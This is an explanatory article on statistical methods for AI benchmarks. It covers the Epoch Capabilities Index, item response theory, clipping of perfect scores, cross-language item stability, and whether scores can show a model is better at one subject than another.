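Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, far from the 50% point that defines its difficulty.

The estimate can be unreliable. Suppose only two models have taken a new 100-question benchmark, and their abilities, known from other exams, are 2.0 and 2.5. The weaker model answers one question correctly, and the stronger answers two, three or four.

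| Stronger model's score | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 4% | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Four right answers instead of two lower the estimated difficulty by 1.7 units, or about three years of progress at the rate above. Compared with a score of 3%, one lucky answer lowers the estimate by about 0.4, while one unlucky answer raises it by 1.2. Chance errors therefore don't cancel out, and on average they make the exam look too hard.

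The problem disappears once models reach the middle of the curve. If the two models scored 40% and 60%, one more right answer from the stronger model would change the estimated difficulty by only about 0.01. It is therefore much safer to compare the difficulty of two exams in different subjects when several models have scored between about 20% and 80% on both. A new chemistry benchmark on which every model scores below 5% could, largely by chance, look several years harder than an established mathematics benchmark.

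### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

The ECI applies this method to a growing collection of results, which covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI rescales the scores to more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It also calculates separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering.

In theory, a ten-point rise on Epoch AI's index represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Before the latest change of method, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

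Because benchmarks have different slopes, equal gains in percentage points can represent very different amounts of progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
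| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years of progress on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. If two subjects' exams differed like this, models would appear to improve much faster in one subject even if their ability in both grew at the same rate.

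In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for estimating the index. The old method searched for the single best set of abilities, difficulties and slopes, while the new one works out a range of plausible values for them from the scores and some loose starting assumptions. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as one reason for the change. Each model's published score is the average of its plausible values, with an interval covering the middle 90%.

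The new version also treats some benchmarks as noisier than others, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI fixes the positions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record with a score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. They estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both estimates rely on describing each model with a single number. If Opus 5.5 is better at some subjects and Astra at others, 72% isn't the probability that Astra is better in any particular subject.

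A model's score can change even when its own results haven't, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's score as 166, three points below the later figure. New results could explain this change better than the new method, which moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. A lead of two or three points is therefore about as large as the revisions.

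Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI. Hong tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A model with a high ECI does well on the hardest benchmarks in the collection, but those benchmarks may have little in common with a particular job.

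### What is a perfect score worth?

Epoch AI now uses a statistical distribution that can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

Given ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, a score of 99% on that benchmark alone implies an ECI of about 167, while 99.9% implies about 178. The actual effect on the index should be smaller, because a model's estimate also depends on its other scores. But the leading models now come close to a perfect score on some of the hardest exams, such as GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and the index gives a lot of weight to hard benchmarks.

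Scores just below 100% also give imprecise estimates of ability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an error of three percentage points corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points when a model scores 50%, and to about 3 when it scores 95%. One mistake in a small exam's answer key can therefore change the best model's estimated ability more than several wrong answers would change a mid-scoring model's. The basic formula sets the maximum score at 100% even when some questions are faulty, so it treats a model that has answered every sound question correctly as if it had missed some.

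### Fitting single questions instead of whole benchmarks

The ECI starts from each model's average on each benchmark. Item response theory normally starts from the full response matrix. Its most common models are versions of one formula:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the item's slope and c is its guessing parameter, the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. With a = 1 and c = 0, this is the Rasch, or one-parameter, model. The two-parameter model estimates a slope for each item, and the three-parameter model also estimates c.

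Suppose two items each have four options, so that c is 25%, and a difficulty of 1. On the item with a slope of 2, a model of ability 0 answers correctly 34% of the time and a model of ability 2 does so 91% of the time. On the item with a slope of 0.5, the figures are 53% and 72%. The item with the steeper slope separates the two models much better, although both items have the same difficulty.

A chemistry benchmark may have a shallow slope because its questions range from easy to very hard, or because many of them are poor at separating strong models from weak ones. Average scores hide this difference, but the response matrix can help to tell the two apart. It can also expose questions that may have the wrong answer key, such as one that weak models answer "correctly" more often than strong models do. Once two exams' scales have been linked by other means, an analyst can also use the matrix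 to reweight the exams to a common mix of difficulty.

Ho and colleagues give another reason to prefer item-level data, which is that their result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Suppose a model has scores on five benchmarks, and someone splits one of them into two halves of similar difficulty. That benchmark now supplies two of the model's six scores instead of one of five, so it has more influence on the model's estimated ability, although no answer has changed. The number of questions in a benchmark had no direct effect on its weight in their fit, so a score on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, counted as much as a score on MMLU, which has about 16,000.

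They used average scores because many benchmarks publish nothing else, and they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks and difficulties. They see collecting item-level results for many good benchmarks, and refitting the scale from those, as a promising next step. Evaluators could release such results without revealing the questions, since the calculation needs only an identifier for each item and a record of which models got it right.

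### When item-level estimates fail

Item difficulty is harder to estimate for AI benchmarks than for most human exams, because AI benchmarks have many items and few test-takers. A school exam may have dozens of questions and thousands of candidates. Stanford AIMS Lab's response matrix for Humanity's Last Exam has 1,792 items but only 19 models, so each difficulty estimate uses only 19 answers.

With so few test-takers, the difficulty of a single item is very uncertain. If we already know the models' abilities and each model has a 50% chance on the item, which is the most informative case, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.58 Rasch units with 12 models, 0.2 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. An error of 0.58 units would make a model's 50% chance on an item look like 36% or 64%. If all 12 models answer the item correctly, we learn only that it is easy for them, and its estimated difficulty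 depends on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined these problems by simulation. They took realistic item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks, and generated artificial response matrices from three common IRT models. Because they had set the true abilities and difficulties themselves, they could check how well each estimation method recovered them. They did this under 18,000 sets of conditions, with four methods:

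| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Finds the item parameters that best explain the answers, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many plausible sets of parameters, which takes a lot of computation |
| Variational inference | Approximates those plausible sets with a simpler distribution, which is much faster |
| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains a neural network with separate branches for test-takers and items |

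Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes produced unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. The second condition is a serious problem for AI because abilities may form clusters. For example, a dataset may contain many small open models, a few leading ones and little in between, and adding twenty more versions of the same small model wouldn't fill the gap.

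An analyst with only a few models and a very large exam may therefore have no method that is both reliable and able to run. Jiang and colleagues argue that IRT can be used for AI only with enough models and diagnostic checks, and their simulations are meant to identify when it supports a claim and when it could distort one. A fit that predicts scores well overall could still misestimate the difficulty of many individual items, so an analyst who wants to match chemistry items with mathematics items needs stronger evidence than a good overall fit.

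### Does a question keep its difficulty in another language?

Even with enough models, an item's difficulty may not be a stable property of the item. Translation is a favourable test of this because a translated question is meant to require exactly the same knowledge. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave two exams to about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. One was MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, in 11 languages. The other was a selection of 400 questions from Global MMLU, covering six subject groups in seven languages.

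The researchers fitted a separate IRT model for each language and compared how the items ranked in each. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking is the same in every language. If the rankings were unrelated, W would average about 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU, range across subject groups |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
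| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.408 | 0.365 to 0.547 |
| Slope (two-parameter model) | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 |

Difficulty carries over moderately well. On MGSM, W was 0.544, which is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.5 between the difficulty rankings in two languages. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in the other subjects, with an average W of 0.65 compared with 0.56. Slopes hardly carry over, and in at least one subject group they agreed no better than unrelated rankings would.

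When Dhar and colleagues split the AI models in half and fitted each half separately, the item estimates within a language agreed strongly. This suggests that random error isn't the main cause of the differences between languages for the two- and three-parameter models. The differences could come from the translations, or from AI models handling some words and topics better in one language than in another.

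Dhar and colleagues then looked for the items that had changed. They couldn't directly compare an item's estimated difficulty in English and Swahili, because the models may be weaker overall in Swahili and each language's scale has its own zero. They lined up the two scales using an anchor, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, which they assumed were equally hard in both. They then tested the other items one by one.

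On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Swahili had the highest shares, at 63% on MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69% on MMLU. Among the items that differed, the change in difficulty shifted the chance of success by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

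These percentages leave out the anchor items, which the researchers selected for their stability. If none of the anchors changed, the figures for all items would be about 36% and 24%. The anchors also can't reveal a change that affects every item equally. If translation made all the questions one unit harder, the method would treat this as a fall in the models' ability.

Rankings of models were more robust than the difficulties of single items. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items using their estimated difficulties in one language, then ranked models that had played no part in the estimates on those same items in another language. With the one-parameter model, the typical correlation with the ranking on the full exam was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. Errors in single items partly cancel when an exam has many of them, so a scale can order models well even if it misjudges the difficulty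 of many questions. (On MGSM, choosing half of the items at random within one language preserved the ranking about as well, so the difficulty estimates added little there.)

The study used small models and only two exams, and larger models may be more consistent across languages. But chemistry and mathematics exams are harder to link than translations of the same exam because they share no items. An analyst can't look for stable items to use as an anchor, and has to rely on assumptions about the models that took both exams.

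## Can a common scale show that a model is better at one subject than another?

Suppose model X scores 73% on a mathematics exam and 50% on a chemistry exam, while model Y scores 50% and 27%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the questions within an exam are equally hard, that guessing never gives a correct answer, and that the scores follow the Rasch formula. A model's ability may differ between subjects. The table shows three sets of abilities that would produce these scores, with the mathematics exam's difficulty set to 0 in each.

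| Difficulty of the chemistry exam | X in mathematics | X in chemistry | Y in mathematics | Y in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the chemistry exam has a difficulty of 0, both models are better at mathematics. If its difficulty is 1, they are equally good at both subjects, and if it is 3, they are better at chemistry. We can conclude from the scores only that X leads Y by one unit in each subject, which is true at any of these difficulties.

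The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so an analyst can add any number k to every ability and difficulty in chemistry, leave mathematics unchanged, and predict exactly the same scores. Testing a thousand more AI models would measure the differences in ability between them more precisely, but it would not help determine k.

When all subjects share a single scale, the choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons, because changing it shifts everything by the same amount. When abilities are measured separately for each subject, every subject has its own zero. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, so after an analyst sets the zero for one, there are 13 left to set. Each of these choices affects whether models look better or worse at that subject than at the first.

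NAEP, the survey of American pupils, develops each subject's scores independently, so *NAEP Scale Scores*, from the US government's education statistics agency, NCES, rules out comparisons between subjects. A 240 in reading can't be compared with a 240 in mathematics, even though both scales run from 0 to 500 for younger pupils. NCES's technical documentation, *NAEP Scales*, explains that the zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary constants. Statisticians might first set the pupils' average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, then convert the results to the published range.

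### What the scores can establish

Although the scores can't show which subject a model is better at, they can show how its profile differs from another model's. Add a model Z that scores 88% in mathematics and 27% in chemistry. Z leads X by one unit in mathematics and trails it by one unit in chemistry. Compared with X, then, Z leans two units further towards mathematics:

(Z's lead over X in mathematics) − (Z's lead over X in chemistry) = 1 − (−1) = 2

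Any k added in chemistry raises both models equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. But Z may still be better at chemistry than at mathematics. If the chemistry exam has a difficulty of 5, X's abilities are 1 in mathematics and 5 in chemistry, and Z's are 2 and 4. Both models are then better at chemistry, X by 4 and Z by 2.

This comparison of profiles assumes that a unit means the same amount of ability in both subjects. The plain Rasch model gives every question a slope of 1, so one extra unit always multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7. If the slopes are unknown, an analyst can also stretch a subject's scale. Feuerstahler and Wilson (2021), in *Scale Alignment in the Between-Item Multidimensional Partial Credit Model*, write the general transformation as

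new ability = r × old ability + s

where r stretches the scale and s shifts it. Difficulties change in the same way, slopes are divided by r, and the predictions stay the same. If r is 2 in chemistry, X's lead over Y grows to two units there and stays at one in mathematics. So even the statement that X leads by the same amount in both subjects depends on the choice of units.

Some conclusions hold under any positive stretch of the subject scales. Z still leads X in mathematics and trails it in chemistry, so Z still leans further towards mathematics than X does. The conclusion can change when one model leads in both subjects. Suppose a model leads X by two units in mathematics and one in chemistry. Stretching the chemistry scale by a factor of three makes its chemistry lead three units, and the model now seems to lean towards chemistry instead of mathematics. Claims about profiles are therefore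 safest when one model leads in one subject and the other leads in the other.

Results in sport have the same ambiguity. If the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, luck may matter less in tennis, or the gaps between leading tennis players may be wider than those between leading football teams. Win rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Likewise, if good models score much higher than weak ones in a subject, its questions may be better at telling them apart, or the models may differ more in ability in that subject.

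Even where the data contain some information about slopes, there may be too little to use. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, tried to estimate both the slope of hard tasks and any extra advantage that newer models have on those tasks. Newer models tend to have higher overall ability, so a steeper slope by itself predicts that they will do especially well on hard tasks. As a result, a steep slope with no extra advantage fitted the data almost as well as a shallower slope with a large advantage. If newer models had improved most in mathematics, an analyst could have the same trouble telling whether they had an extra advantage in mathematics or the mathematics questions had steeper slopes.

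### What would it take to compare the subjects?

To conclude that a model is better at one subject than another, an analyst has to assume that something is equal across the subjects. The table shows four such assumptions applied to model X, which scored 73% in mathematics and 50% in chemistry. The experts' scores and the raters' verdict are invented.

| Assumption | What follows for X | Main cost |
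|---|---|---|
| Each model has one ability for all subjects | Equally able in both, and the chemistry exam is one unit harder | Rules out the difference in question |
| Mathematicians (73%) and chemists (27%) are equally good at their own subjects | One unit better at chemistry | Depends on which experts took the exams |
| Raters place both exams at the same level, and the levels match | One unit better at mathematics | Depends on the raters' scale |
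| Certain questions are equally hard in both subjects | Depends on results for those questions | Such questions may not exist |

The same two scores support three different answers, and nothing in them favours one assumption over another.

Assuming a single ability takes the least work because it needs no new data, but it rules out the possibility that a model is better at chemistry than at mathematics. Any difference in the model's results must then come from the exams or from chance. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, accept that the assumption is false and use it for simplicity. In their own data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography benchmark that uses images.

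Z-scores rest on a milder assumption, that the group of models as a whole is equally able in each subject, though individual models may differ. Feuerstahler and Wilson point out that they also treat a standard deviation in one subject as equivalent to a standard deviation in any other.

Feuerstahler and Wilson favour a different method, called scale alignment, which aims to assign the same difficulty to questions with the same success rate, whatever their subject. One version fits all the questions twice, first as if they belonged to a single subject and then with a separate ability for each subject. It then shifts and stretches each subject's scale until the average and spread of its difficulties match those from the single-subject fit. For X and Y, this would make the chemistry exam one unit harder and the models equally good at both subjects. Alignment could still show that Z is relatively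 better at mathematics, but if all the models were better at chemistry, it would attribute their higher scores to easier questions. Feuerstahler and Wilson note that several different alignments may satisfy their criterion. They regard this as a feature of the method, but it means two careful analysts could reach different answers about the same model.

Equal units are easier to justify than equal zeros. Davison, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, describe a student who switched his planned career from engineering to medicine after scoring higher in reading and writing than in mathematics on a US practice admissions test. The scores could show that he was better at reading and writing only if the two scales had the same unit and the same zero, but the test's makers had probably standardised each scale separately.

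Davison and colleagues' statistical model splits performance into a general ability and a specific ability for each area. If it fits the data well enough, it puts the areas in equal units but doesn't give them the same zero. Researchers then couldn't tell whether a pupil is better at reading or mathematics, but they could tell which one pupils improve faster in, because a rate of improvement depends only on differences between scores. For AI models, they could likewise compare rates of progress between subjects, provided that the general ability means the same thing in both.

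Shared questions can also set the zero point. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which studies cultural knowledge in different languages, assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally difficult in every language. If a model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly in English and a 50% chance in Swahili, the difficulty cancels out, and the model is one unit better in English. This is a strong assumption even for translations, since Dhar and colleagues found that many questions differ in difficulty between languages.

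Some problems, such as calculating the rate of a reaction, require both chemistry and mathematics. A wrong answer doesn't show which subject the model struggled with, and a problem's difficulty as chemistry may be only weakly related to its difficulty as mathematics.

### Epoch AI's scores for single subjects

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how it calculates the first two:

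1. Take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI.
2. Keep those values fixed and re-estimate each model's ability from its scores in one subject only.
3. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general index.

A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. These scores show that the model is better at mathematics than a typical model with a general ECI of 155, but not that it is better at mathematics than at other subjects.

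Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) used these scores to compare Anthropic's models with others. In most generations, Claude models scored higher in software engineering than on the general index, and they tended to score lower in mathematics. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

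The finding holds up well against the shift argument because it compares Claude with other models in each subject. If every mathematics benchmark were ten points easier than Epoch AI's estimate, every model's estimated mathematical ability would fall by ten points and Claude would still trail its peers. Stretching the mathematics scale would change the size of the shortfall but not its direction. The finding doesn't show that Claude is worse at mathematics than at software engineering in absolute terms.

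Epoch AI also warns that these scores reflect how difficult tasks are on average for AI models, not for people. If chemistry were easy for nearly all models but hard for people, a chemistry version of the index would put a typical model's chemistry score close to its general score, because the models' shared strength would lower the benchmarks' estimated difficulty.

The gap between a subject score and the general score also depends on which benchmarks go into the general score. Suppose a model's ability is 160 in software engineering and 150 in mathematics, and the general score is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the general score is 155, so the model is five points above it in software and five below in mathematics. If software gets 80% of the weight, the general score is 158, so the model is two points above it in software and eight below in mathematics, and seems to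 have a small strength and a large weakness. The difference between the two subject scores is ten points in both cases, so it summarises the model's profile better than either gap from the general score.

The rescaling in step 3 could understate Claude's weakness in mathematics, because one of the two models with a fixed score is a Claude model. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 126 and GPT-5 would score 150 on the mathematics benchmarks alone. Raising Sonnet to 130 while keeping GPT-5 at 150 also raises a later Claude model from 138 to 140. If that model's general score is 142, its shortfall in mathematics shrinks from four points to two.

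The small number of benchmarks is another reason for caution, since Epoch AI requires only two in a subject. It calculates part of its margin of error by repeatedly drawing a model's benchmarks at random, with repeats allowed. For a model with only two mathematics benchmarks, half of these draws contain the same benchmark twice. The resulting interval gives little information about how the model would do on a third. A gap of one point, like those for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could easily be due to the choice of benchmarks.

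The cybersecurity version needs an extra step because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI first fits a new version of the general scale with 34 cybersecurity benchmarks added, then re-estimates the models' abilities from the cybersecurity results. A chemistry or biology index might need the same step if the general index had few benchmarks in those subjects.

### Why subject scores can't compare long-term progress

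Epoch AI also warns against using its subject scores to compare long-term progress, because the method makes every subject's scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose an independent measure showed that models improved by 20 points in mathematics while the general index rose by 10. Their scores on mathematics benchmarks would rise twice as fast as their scores on benchmarks in a typical subject. The general fit, which allows only one ability per model, would reproduce this by doubling the slopes of the mathematics benchmarks. When Epoch AI then used those slopes to re-estimate mathematical ability, it would find a rise of only 10 points.

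The rescaling has a similar effect because it sets the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 at 20 points in every subject. This makes the mathematics and software indexes rise at similar rates, and a reader who plotted them together might mistake that for evidence that progress had been equally fast in both.

The scores can still show shorter-term changes, such as a sudden jump in one subject or a family of models going from below its general score to above it. The possible narrowing of Claude's gap in mathematics is an example of the second.

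### Are the sizes of the gaps real?

The argument so far relies on an S-shaped (logistic) curve to convert scores into abilities. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the sizes of the gaps between models depend more on this curve than on anything in the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability under the logistic curve, and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. A different curve would give different ratios, and when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, it fitted their scores about as well.

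The choice can change conclusions about subjects. Suppose model W scores 95% in mathematics and 73% in chemistry, while model X again scores 73% and 50%.

| Curve, with the same slope in both subjects | W's lead in mathematics | W's lead in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.9 units | 1.0 unit |
| Straight line | 22 points | 23 points |

W's advantage over X is about twice as large in mathematics as in chemistry with the logistic curve, but slightly larger in chemistry with the straight line. W leads in both subjects either way, so the choice between the two doesn't affect the order of the models, but it does change the subject in which W's lead is larger.

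Lewis doubts even more that one shape of curve suits every benchmark. The ECI lets difficulty and slope vary between benchmarks but uses the logistic form for all of them. There is no obvious reason why success at chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks should rise with ability in the same way. If an analyst lets each benchmark have its own shape and requires only that better models score higher, the results rank the models, but the distances between them have no meaning.

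The Rasch model partly solves this problem by assuming that all questions have the same slope. One unit of ability then always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so differences on the scale have a definite meaning. Lewis replies that the scale measures how well an AI model answers mathematics questions, which may not be proportional to how good it is at mathematics. Someone with twice the odds of success on an exam needn't be twice as useful to a mathematician. Most collections of benchmarks, including the ECI's, also have slopes that vary too much for the plain Rasch model.

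Changes in the benchmarks may also distort trends. The ECI rose faster from about 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Evaluators introduced many new reasoning benchmarks around the same time, and Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The mathematics benchmarks follow a similar pattern. MATH Level 5, the only one in Epoch AI's mathematics group from before 2024, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones. The fit is supposed to correct for such differences, but it does so only if the assumed curve is right. Part of the apparent acceleration in mathematics could therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

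Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks might have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them scored near the maximum, where a curve is hard to estimate. The acceleration could also be real, and the fit could be handling the steeper benchmarks correctly.

### How much of the scale survives?

Epoch AI treats the size of a gap as more meaningful than Lewis would, since in theory it counts a ten-point rise as the same improvement anywhere on the index. But it says other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. Ho and colleagues are more cautious. They say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, but argue that many uses of the scale don't require knowing this.

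The comments on Lewis's post contain little outright disagreement, and one commenter says that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with its argument. Another objects that temperature scales are less straightforward than Lewis suggests, since different ways of measuring heat can give scales that agree only at the points where someone has set them to match. On this view, engineers can do without a uniquely correct scale as long as their measurement predicts the outcomes they care about, and they keep checking that it does. This is a good defence of using the ECI to predict scores on new benchmarks. It helps less in judging whether a model is better at chemistry than at mathematics, because it isn't clear what outcome would show that the answer was right.

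Lewis also concedes that changing the curve would barely alter the broad picture. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so a chart of one looks much like a chart of the other. Doubts about the curve matter most for small gaps between leading models and for claims that one gap is larger than another. A comparison of a model's leads in two subjects depends on which gap is larger, unless the model leads in one subject and trails in the other. An analyst could test such a comparison by refitting the scale with several curves and checking whether the larger lead stays in the same subject.

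*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* questions whether combining benchmarks is worth the effort, and suggests tracking specific milestones or comparing samples of models' work side by side. Lewis similarly recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. Money is the same unit in chemistry and mathematics, but a company might pay more for a model's help with chemistry because new drugs are worth more than new theorems, even if the model were better at mathematics.

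## Does a high score in one subject predict a high score in another?

Predicting scores is a more modest goal than comparing abilities. We can check whether models with high mathematics scores usually have high chemistry scores too, even though we may not know whether a model is better at mathematics or at chemistry. Predicting a model's actual percentage is much harder than predicting its rank among other models.

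Five models might score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% in mathematics and, in the same order, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% in chemistry. The mathematics ranking would predict the chemistry ranking perfectly, but each model's mathematics score would overestimate its chemistry score by 30 points. An analyst who had both scores for four of the models could predict the fifth model's chemistry score well by subtracting 30 points from its mathematics score. The analyst could not assume the same difference for another chemistry exam.

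Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that models' rankings carry over between tests far better than their scores do. The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* reports that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Hardt adds that rankings on ImageNet largely match those on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The rankings also stayed the same when researchers retrained the main models of that era on a deliberately very different dataset.

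Hardt doubts that language models' rankings are as stable as those of ImageNet models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same pictures, but developers train language models on different text, so a weaker model may outrank a stronger one because it has seen more material like the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

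A model's percentage score on a single exam can change a lot when the exam's errors are corrected. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review the questions and answer keys of several physics benchmarks. After they corrected wrong keys and repaired or dropped flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If someone had used the model's results in other subjects to forecast a score of 50%, the forecast would have been nearly right before the review and almost 30 points too low after it.

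### How closely do rankings agree?

Epoch AI compares benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation is 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method swap the last two figures, but it also describes correlations as "nearly as high" between categories as within them, which fits only the order given here. It puts the number of benchmarks at 17 in one place and 15 in another.)

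A rank correlation is easier to interpret as the chance that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, that chance is about 75% for a correlation of 0.68, about 80% for 0.79, and 50% for unrelated rankings. Knowing which model is better at mathematics therefore helps in guessing which is better at coding, but the guess will be wrong for about one pair in four.

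Chance errors in scores lower every correlation, so even two exams that measure exactly the same ability won't rank models identically. The 0.68 correlation between benchmarks in different categories is therefore more impressive than it looks next to a perfect 1, since it is only about 0.11 below the 0.79 typically found within a category.

We can't learn much about chemistry and biology from these figures, because Epoch AI's four categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common. With five models, swapping first and third place on one benchmark lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.6.

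### Why mixing old and new models raises the correlation

A correlation also depends on which models go into it. In this invented example, four models date from 2023 and four from 2026.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10% | 20% |
| B | 2023 | 15% | 30% |
| C | 2023 | 20% | 15% |
| D | 2023 | 25% | 25% |
| E | 2026 | 70% | 75% |
| F | 2026 | 75% | 85% |
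| G | 2026 | 80% | 70% |
| H | 2026 | 85% | 80% |

The rank correlation between mathematics and chemistry scores is 0 among the four older models and 0 among the four newer ones. Across all eight it is 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch AI's overall median. This correlation arises entirely because the newer models are better at both subjects. The mathematics scores of E, F, G and H would not help someone choose between them for chemistry.

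Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. A reading test called Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

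Newer models' advantage is stronger on some exams than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models' release dates with their success rates when given a large amount of computation. The newer of two models did better in roughly 93% of pairs on FrontierMath and 87% on HLE, but in only about 53% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Newer models' general superiority would therefore make scores on FrontierMath and HLE correlate even if the two exams had nothing else in common, but it would do little to make either correlate with scores on HealthBench.

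One remedy is to remove the trend over time before calculating the correlation. For each benchmark, the analyst fits a line that predicts a model's score from its release date, then keeps only the difference between each model's actual and predicted scores. A model that scores 80% when the line predicts 70% gets +10. If models that beat the trend in mathematics also tend to beat it in chemistry, scores in the two subjects are related by more than their shared improvement over time.

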